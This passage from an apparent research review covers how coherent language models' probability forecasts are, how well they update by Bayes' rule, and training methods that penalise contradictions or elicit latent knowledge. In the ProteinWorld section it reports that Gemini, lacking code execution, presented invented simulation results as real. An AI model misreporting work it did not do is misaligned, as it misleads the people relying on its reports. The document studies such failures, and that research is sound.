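Even calculated answers could be wrong. One item described batteries from two production lines and asked what share would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. Of the batteries that had actually been slow-charged, 67 percent kept their capacity, but most of these came from the line where slow charging worked better. Correcting for this gives 0.605. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the uncorrected share, even though its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605.

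### What makes answers more or less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar varied the questions to see what affects coherence, mostly using GPT-OSS-120B. Linking events made the forecasts less coherent. With two stocks, adding questions about both at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. In the "linked" sets, four joint events divided up one single-stock event, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so no such sum was available. The linked sets yielded 0.001 more profit for events on two stocks and 0.0021 more for events on two days.

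Irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, in some cases by an order of magnitude. "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" both had a significant effect. One of the two largest effects came from a remark in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70 percent. Because the same remark accompanied every question, a model that moves towards 70 percent on both an event and its negation will contradict itself, even if it was coherent before.

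Extra relevant information did not always make the model's answers more coherent. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range helped. Telling it to count the returns in each range itself and then apply its judgement made its answers much less coherent, as did showing it a recent headline about the company.

Averaging up to five answers to each question improved coherence only modestly. An average of several forecasts is never less coherent than the individual forecasts are on average, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases, so there was little randomness to remove.

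Asking all 14 questions in one prompt worked far better, reducing the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its negation also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the results worse.

Potash found no sign that longer reasoning has a similar benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer. DeepSeek used about 16,900 and came third, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so he also compared the three wordings of each item within each model. For all seven models, the correlation between reasoning length and residual size was indistinguishable from zero.

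### Whether incoherent answers are less accurate

A measure of incoherence is most useful if it shows which forecasters, or which of their answers, to trust before the outcomes are known.

Andrews and Sarkar found that their more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models' Brier scores differed much less than their arbitrage profits, ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would have improved their accuracy.

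Paleka and colleagues compared about a dozen forecasters, each a language model with a particular style of prompt. The table shows how closely their incoherence tracked their Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Measure compared with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rules, allowing for noise | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| All ten rules, guaranteed profit | 0.62 | 0.49 |
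| Conditional rule, guaranteed profit | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation rule, guaranteed profit | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row matters because stronger models tend to be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions. Incoherence across all ten rules predicted the Brier score better than the knowledge test did, but with so few forecasters the difference may be due to chance. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

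Potash instead compared items within each model, which removes differences in general ability between models. In every model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for items with residuals above 0.5 as for items with residuals of at most 0.1.

Part of this correlation is mechanical. The direct answer and the decomposition estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them cannot exceed the sum of their errors:

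|r| ≤ error of direct answer + error of decomposition.

If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. Real errors need not behave this way, but the figure suggests that the lowest of Potash's correlations may reflect little more than arithmetic. A large residual is still a useful warning, because it means that one of the two estimates must be far from the truth.

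The residual does not show whether the direct answer or the decomposition is more accurate. When the two clearly disagreed, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini and 28 percent for Haiku. For every model, the decomposition was closer on fewer than half of all items, so replacing direct answers with decompositions would not be a safe general rule.

### Repairing answers without retraining

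If coherent forecasters are more accurate, it is tempting to conclude that making a forecaster coherent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program they call ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers without changing the model:

1. It generates a related question, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks the model both questions.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against those answers, and returns the one for the original question.

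If the model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, the program returns 0.55 for rain. For two paraphrases of a question, it averages the log-odds of the answers.

The corrected answers can still conflict. Suppose a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The program corrects the first question to about 0.55 using the second, but corrects the second to about 0.65 using the third. Paleka and colleagues therefore also ran the program repeatedly on its own output. This becomes expensive quickly. With all ten rules, they estimated a cost of about two cents per question for one round and 2,500 dollars for four, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini. They tried only three of the rules. These are the results on the news questions after four rounds:

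| Rule used for the repair | Violation of that rule | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair worked for the rule it targeted. But repairing negations raised the average violation of the conditional rule from 0.062 to 0.131 and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because they combine several estimates and averaging forecasts often helps. Paleka and colleagues concluded that making forecasts satisfy one rule does not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

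The worse Brier score does not contradict the theorem about the closest coherent forecast, which guarantees only a better total score for the event and its negation. The table scores only the answer to the original question. If the model was worse at answering negated questions, combining the two answers would make the better one less accurate.

Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they changed only the prompt. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations on paraphrased questions became slightly more common, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

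A forecaster could also pass many checks by being uninformative. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 0.5 to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. This strategy would fail the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That is one reason to use many rules at once.

### Contradictory answers and contradictory beliefs

A model's answers can contradict each other because of how they were obtained, even if what the model has learned is consistent. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not, and obtained probabilities in two ways. The first method compared the probabilities of the model starting its reply with "yes" and with "no", and the second asked it to write down a number. On average, the probabilities that the label applied and that it did not added up to 0.74 with the first method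 and 1.05 with the second. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while with the second it accepted both in 47. At least some of the incoherence must therefore come from the method.

Matta and colleagues point out that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method does not report them faithfully, or both. In any of these cases, they add, the numbers are unsuitable for uses that need coherent probabilities.

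They also show how a confident model can appear coherent. They used two-step questions, which can be answered correctly only if the second step is right. Given the answer to the first step, a coherent model should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model stated its confidence in words, it broke this rule only 4.9 percent of the time. But it was almost always nearly certain, and a probability of 1 for the whole question is consistent with a probability of 1 for each step because 1 × 1 = 1.

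Matta and colleagues then estimated the same model's confidence by having it answer each question 16 times and counting how many answers agreed. These estimates covered a wider range, and the violation rate rose to 31 percent. The model's stated confidences also failed a different check, because its probabilities for competing answers added up to about 6 on average instead of 1.

Potash reduced this problem by choosing only items whose correct probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, but between 7 and 10 percent of each model's answers were still at or beyond his limits of 0.01 and 0.99. The choice of limits affected the results for some models. When he moved them to 0.001 and 0.999, Gemini's average residual rose from 0.26 to 0.37. In the stock experiments, a model that had memorised the outcomes and always answered 0 or 1 would show no incoherence.

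Two systems can differ in coherence even when they are similarly confident. Li and colleagues compared Qwen, using the yes-or-no method, with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of the probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.064 for Jev and 0.293 for Qwen. The gap was just as large on pairs where the two systems gave the label similar probabilities. Jev was still incoherent, as its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 1.14 on average.

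The studies are also narrow. Andrews and Sarkar tested only stock returns, and they caution that a different question format might change their ranking of models. Potash's comparison rests on 90 items, many with invented names so that the models could not answer from memory, and his estimates of persistent incoherence have wide intervals. Some of what Li and colleagues measured may be sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for the equivalent statements "it is not this label" and "it is one of the other two" differed by 0.06 on average, about as much as its violation of the negation rule.

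GPT-OSS-120B's answers are almost perfectly coherent when it sees all 14 questions together. The model may have a coherent view of the stock that it fails to apply when it answers one question at a time, or it may simply make the numbers add up when they are side by side. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may not reflect anything the model believes. They asked the questions in separate sessions because different users usually ask different questions, and those users get contradictory answers whichever explanation is right.

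## Measurements: do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

A model can give fully coherent answers and still update incorrectly on new evidence. Suppose two observers each give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. One has seen no flips, and the other has seen 100, half of them heads. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, Bayes' rule sets the probability of heads at (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). If the next eight flips all land heads, the first observer should say 9/10 = 0.9 and the second 59/110, or about 0.54. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to separate a model's belief from the weight of evidence behind it. A model that moved to 0.9 in both cases would be coherent before and after the flips, but badly wrong in the second case.

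To test whether models follow the law of total probability, Potash asked them what probability they would assign if a source were careful. Researchers test updating by giving a model the evidence itself and comparing its new probability with the one calculated from Bayes' rule.

Researchers can supply the inputs to that calculation or ask the model for them. In the storm example, they could state the prior of 0.3 and the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 in the prompt and check whether the model answers 0.632. If they instead ask the model for its own numbers, and it gives a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, its posterior should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The second method works even when nobody knows the right likelihoods, but a model with absurd likelihoods can pass it.

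### Answers without reasoning

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the second design. For two competing hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they computed

expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ].

Bayes' rule requires the change in log-odds to equal the log of the likelihood ratio. In the cold-front example, rain is three times as likely with a front as without one, so the expected update is log 3, or 1.10. Raising the probability of a front from 0.25 to 0.5 is an update of that size, while raising it only to 0.375 is an update of 0.59.

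Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates, which they computed over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. They tested five families of models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model in each family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
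|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. The coefficient is itself a correlation and ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved a third of the required distance would still score 1. The slope in the last column should be 1, but even the best of these models typically moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this shortfall. They treated the probability of the exact words of a hypothesis or piece of evidence as the model's credence in it,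 and they acknowledge that this may not be the belief a model would act on.

Larger models can err in the opposite direction. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 flips of a biased coin to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and compared their predictions with the formula above. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. Part of the error came from how the flips were presented, because small models gave visibly different answers when the flips came one per message instead of all in one prompt.

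New evidence can make a model's predictions worse. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They took the probabilities from a one-character answer, so the models could not reason before answering. The average squared difference between a model's posterior and the one calculated from its own prior and likelihoods was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A model that was off by 50 percentage points every time would score 0.25. For every model except GPT-4o, the model's posterior predicted the diagnosis less accurately than both its prior and the calculated posterior.

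Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found the reverse on their tasks. Some ways of presenting evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, but updates that departed from Bayes' rule often led to better performance. They conclude that the models' priors and likelihoods describe the world inaccurately. A model with good intuitions may then do better when its updates don't rely on those priors and likelihoods.

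The order of the questions matters too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. Both models' answers came close to Bayes' rule. The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, which means the surgeon must be the doctor whatever the prior. When Claude stated this likelihood first, it gave a posterior of 1 in all 210 sessions. When the likelihood question came last, its median posterior was 0.95, which contradicts the likelihood it then gave.

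### Reasoning and code

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had the same model answer under different conditions. They first tested coherence at a single time, using 30 sets of forecasting questions. Ten sets tested negations, ten tested paraphrases, and ten tested series of thresholds, in which a harder target cannot be more probable than an easier one. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B.

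When each question was asked in its own chat, more than half of the sets of questions contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of Donbass by the end of October 2026, but an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. When the questions shared a chat, contradictions fell to 10 percent of the sets for Gemini and to a single set for Gemma. These rates count any discrepancy, however small, and one pair of questions treated as paraphrases differs in meaning. Qwen gave a 70 percent chance that courts would block certain postal-voting rules and a 60 percent chance that courts would strike them down, which is coherent because a court can block a rule without striking it down.

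The tests of updating used two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal and, after each answer, gives the probability that each candidate fits everything learned so far. Filbry and colleagues compared these probabilities with those calculated from the model's own likelihoods, such as the probability that a zebra would get a "yes" to "does it swim?".

In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model's answer can be checked against an external one. A program generates eight proteins with made-up names and describes how their properties vary. The model receives these distributions, the prior and the results of up to six experiments, and must assign a probability to each protein. Because the proteins are fictional, the model cannot rely on memory.

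In an example with four proteins, an experiment measures a property at −1.4657. The property is normally distributed for each protein, so a standard formula gives likelihoods of 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. With equal priors, Xylocorein's posterior is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 with reasoning turned off, and 0.967 with reasoning turned on, when it worked through the formula.

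This example is typical. Without reasoning, all five models in the main tests diverged substantially from the Bayesian calculation after a few experiments. The recent models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older models did little better than chance. With reasoning, the recent models came close to the exact posterior in ProteinWorld, regardless of the number of experiments. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

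In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on each other in nonlinear ways, so there is no formula for the likelihoods. They have to be estimated by simulating many random proteins of each kind and averaging how well they fit the results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments. The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Bayesian posterior to the model's answer, with probabilities of zero replaced by one in a million.

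| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 | |
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 | 0.001 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, so it reported invented results as though it had. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it reasoned from average values and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42 percent chance of being correct. The divergence penalises this answer heavily because later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Once it could run code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation, and the small remaining difference is consistent with sampling error.

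Bad updates also lead to less useful experiments. In both games, a program chooses the experiment or question that should be most informative given the predictor's current beliefs, so a predictor that has wrongly ruled out a protein will not test for it. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a Bayesian program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian program's. This gap reflects both misreading results and collecting less useful ones. With reasoning, Gemma matched the Bayesian program in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and with code, Gemini matched it in the hard version.

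Models may do worse when they must choose their own evidence. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning brought models closer to people in drawing inferences from evidence, but a gap persisted in acquiring it.

### Predictable changes of mind

Other researchers avoid asking for likelihoods by testing the martingale property. Under this property, a reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. For example, if a coin has landed heads three times in four flips, the formula gives heads a probability of 4/6 on the next flip. The predictor then imagines two more flips, drawing each from its own probabilities.

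| Imagined flips | Chance | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 10/21 | 6/8 |
| One of each | 8/21 | 5/8 |
| Two tails | 3/21 | 4/8 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 14/21, or 4/6, so imagining flips has not changed the forecast. If a model instead treated two imagined heads as the start of a streak and raised its forecast to 0.9, its average would rise from 0.667 to 0.738 without any new evidence about the coin.

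Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin flips and had it generate 25 or 100 more. Most models passed when generating 25, though GPT-4 failed for some coins. Failures were more frequent with 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about symptoms and disease.

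This test is harder to pass on long sequences. Falck and colleagues note that if a model has a small chance p of going wrong at each step, its chance of going wrong somewhere in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At one percent per step, that chance is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. The problem is not confined to synthetic data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that beliefs also drifted early on when a model repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, and explores ways to stabilise them.

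He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to a model's reasoning. A second model read the text and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed before and after reasoning. They then fitted

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

across many questions. The score is β₁, which should be zero if the starting belief does not predict the direction of the change. A score of 0.1 means that if one starting belief is higher than another by 0.5, its expected change is higher by 0.05. Positive scores indicate that a model tends to talk itself further into whatever it already thought, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

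The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero.

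Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If a rating of the starting belief is too high by chance, the measured change is too low by the same amount, which lowers the score. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this bias by using the belief from one step earlier.

A more serious difficulty is that the martingale property averages over the evidence a reasoner expects, whereas the regression averages over actual questions. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on questions where the answer is "yes" 80 percent of the time, and at 0.4 where it is "yes" 20 percent of the time. Reasoning that correctly moves it to 0.8 and 0.2 would produce a large positive score, because the initial probabilities were too cautious. The forecasting results from He and colleagues are evidence against this benign explanation, since setups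 with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of 0.04, forecasts were less accurate than always answering 0.5. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for decisions about papers.

Passing a martingale test is weak evidence of good updating, because a model whose predictions never changed, whatever the evidence, would also pass with a score of exactly zero.

### Why the results differ

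Model age explains only part of the disagreement. Recent models do better than old ones in ProteinWorld but still fail without reasoning. In the coin experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted more than the older, 170-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training as assistants may be the reason.

The ProteinWorld results show that reasoning and tools matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the hard version right with code but did badly on the diabetes records, where it had to answer with a single character. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the failures that Pal, Samanta, Imran and their colleagues report all come from probabilities read off without any reasoning.

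Yet He and colleagues found entrenchment in models that did reason. ProteinWorld states every prior and likelihood, so reasoning well there means setting up a calculation and carrying it out. Questions about elections or contested opinions come with no likelihoods, so the model has to judge how strongly each argument counts. 20 Questions is in between, because the model supplies the likelihoods but most of them concern plain facts about animals. The successes with reasoning and code therefore show that models can apply Bayes' rule to likelihoods they have, but not whether they can estimate good ones for evidence in ordinary language.

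How the probabilities were elicited explains some of the remaining differences. Imran and colleagues used the probabilities of whole phrases in models of up to about 15 billion parameters and found updates that were too small. Samanta and colleagues found updates that were too large mainly in bigger models predicting coin flips. Even reasoning does not guarantee consistency across separate conversations. With reasoning on at a low setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent probability in one chat that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 percent probability in another that it would not.

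## Training experiments: penalising contradictions directly

Repairing a model's answers after it has given them is expensive, and the repaired answers can still conflict with others. Several researchers have therefore tried to train the contradictions out of the model itself. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Generate groups of statements with known logical relations, such as a statement and its negation.
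2. Ask the model for the probability of each statement separately.
3. Compute how far the answers are from coherence.
4. Multiply that number by a weight λ, add it to the training loss, and adjust the model's parameters to lower the total.

For the forecast of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the penalty could be the arbitrage profit, |0.6 + 0.5 − 1| / 2 = 0.05. Lowering either answer reduces the penalty at the same rate, so training pushes both down until they add up to 1. The penalty is zero and has no further effect for any pair that adds up to 1, including 0.55 and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 and 0.99.

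Ordinary training misses such contradictions because it scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains several familiar faults of language models. A sycophantic model, for example, gives different answers to two users who ask the same question but have revealed different opinions, and each answer may look fine alone. They propose a consistency function φ that takes a set of questions with the model's answers and returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. They also propose that training raise the average of φ alongside the usual objective. Developers can add a penalty to the loss, discard inconsistent answers, or find the nearest consistent set of answers and train the model to give those instead.

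### Training on the model's own writing

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) describes an early attempt that used no penalty. Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "before" and "after". They simulated authors who each held a consistent ordering of some of the names, and trained 60 small networks from scratch on the authors' texts. They measured a network's credence by hiding the relation in a sentence about two names and taking the probability that the network assigned to "before".

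The networks gave contradictory probabilities even though every text in their training data was consistent. Some failed more than 15 percent of the transitivity checks, which required the probability of "a before c" to be at least the product of the probabilities of "a before b" and "b before c". Betz and Richardson suspect that training merges different writers' opinions one sentence at a time, which can produce voting paradoxes. Suppose three writers hold the orders abc, bca and cab. Two of the three put a before b, and two put b before c, but only one puts a before c. A network that matched these shares would give "a before c" a probability of 1/3, which is less than the required 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

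This example also shows a weakness in the check, because the three probabilities are coherent. They are the average of three consistent orderings. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their transitivity rule is not a law of probability.

They then trained each network on its own writing. In each of 300 steps, the network wrote texts starting from its strongest beliefs and trained on the most confident results, mixed with sentences from the original authors. Afterwards, it broke the transitivity rule less often and came closer to satisfying the multiplication rule behind Bayes' rule. But it still often failed to give a probability near 1 to a sentence that followed from the ones just shown to it, especially if it had previously given that sentence a very low probability.

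In the last stage, the networks received a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Networks that kept training on text they newly generated came to rate the sentence as likely true and adjusted their credences in related sentences roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Others trained on the new sentence together with a record of their old credences. Their credences collapsed to about 0.5, which is uninformative, and their transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

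### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used consistency to look for what a model knows, as opposed to what it says. Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the model unchanged. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and records the model's internal activations for each. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the final word is no longer the most obvious difference between them. A small probe then converts the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. Training adjusts only the probe, to minimise

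L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. It would therefore be zero if both answers to every question got 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which adds 0.25 to the loss in that case. The whole loss is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by placing wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while its probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent.

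In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature satisfies these conditions, though Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to do so. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The first term of the loss is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is zero too, and the probe has a perfect loss even though it detects only whether the number of letters is even.

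They also proved a version for imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions. The loss stays the same if its second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. For any probe and any set of answers, there is then another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers.

These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but training might still find the truth if it were the most prominent feature in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.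 A standard method with no consistency term, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, behaved similarly. The consistency loss may therefore have contributed little to the original success.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, drew more heavily on what the model had learned from text. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels a set of statements true or false and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for labels with a high score

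U = α × Σ log P(label i | statement i, all other labels) − contradictions.

The first part is high if the model can guess each label from the others, which it can do when the labels follow a concept it already has. Labelling every statement true would also make the first part high, so the second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled true. Labelling everything false would still pass this check. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds others one at a time and repairs contradictions as they appear.

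Models trained this way matched models trained on the correct labels in judging mathematical solutions and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The method failed when they asked the model which of two poems was better and secretly counted any poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. The labels were no better than random, because nothing led the model to connect good poetry with the sun.

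A common worry is that such methods could settle on a consistent but false system of beliefs, like a conspiracy theory. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the model's earlier training already makes most false systems score badly, because they conflict with what the model learned from text. That training gives little protection against falsehoods that are common in the text.

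*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports harder tests in which several of these methods did badly, including contrast-consistent search and a relative of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic.

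### A bettor's profit as the penalty

Dragonevskiy applied the full method to a model's stated probabilities. He first measured how incoherent four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters already were. He had decided beforehand to close the project if the median incoherence within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0 to 0.024, which met that condition.

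When he reanalysed the same data, he found much larger contradictions between formats. A bettor trading on one Qwen2.5 model's answers to the same question in Russian and in English would have earned a guaranteed profit of 0.151 per unit of stake on average. Since the stake covers two tickets, the two answers differed by about 30 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version, for which the profit was 0.064, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about which mountains were higher and which rivers were longer. These results fit his theorem that next-token training can make answers depend on wording, although he notes that finding a pattern afterwards does not test the theorem.

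For the first training experiment he used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A control group of four runs trained on facts of known truth, using the log score. In four other runs, he added a penalty with λ = 1, equal to the profit on two kinds of bet:

- |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2, for a statement and its negation in the same format
- |p(A in one format) − p(A in the other)| / 2, for the same statement in two formats.

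Median incoherence on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But in half the penalised runs, accuracy fell to chance on questions that required combining two comparisons, such as which of three people is tallest. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave everything a probability of 0.5. In the other, its answers were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts.

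### Why known facts help

Both kinds of collapse satisfy the penalty completely. The table compares four pairs of answers about a statement that is true and its negation.

| Answers (statement, negation) | Penalty | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The penalty is the same for the last three pairs, but the Brier score clearly separates them. It also rates the incoherent answers in the first row above two of the coherent pairs. For his second experiment, Dragonevskiy therefore added an "anchor" to the loss,

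μ(p − t)²,

where t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and μ = 0.5. The log score in the first experiment had already rewarded correct answers about facts. The anchor applied to the statements in the penalised groups themselves, including the negations, whenever he knew whether they were true.

A proper score also doesn't force the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1. If 70 percent of a group of statements are true and the network cannot distinguish the true ones, its expected Brier score is lowest when it assigns 0.7 to each statement and 0.3 to each negation, so the same probabilities minimise both the anchor and the coherence penalty. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search does push probabilities towards 0 and 1, because it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the loss for calibrated answers of 0.7 and 0.3 but nothing for answers of 1 and 0.

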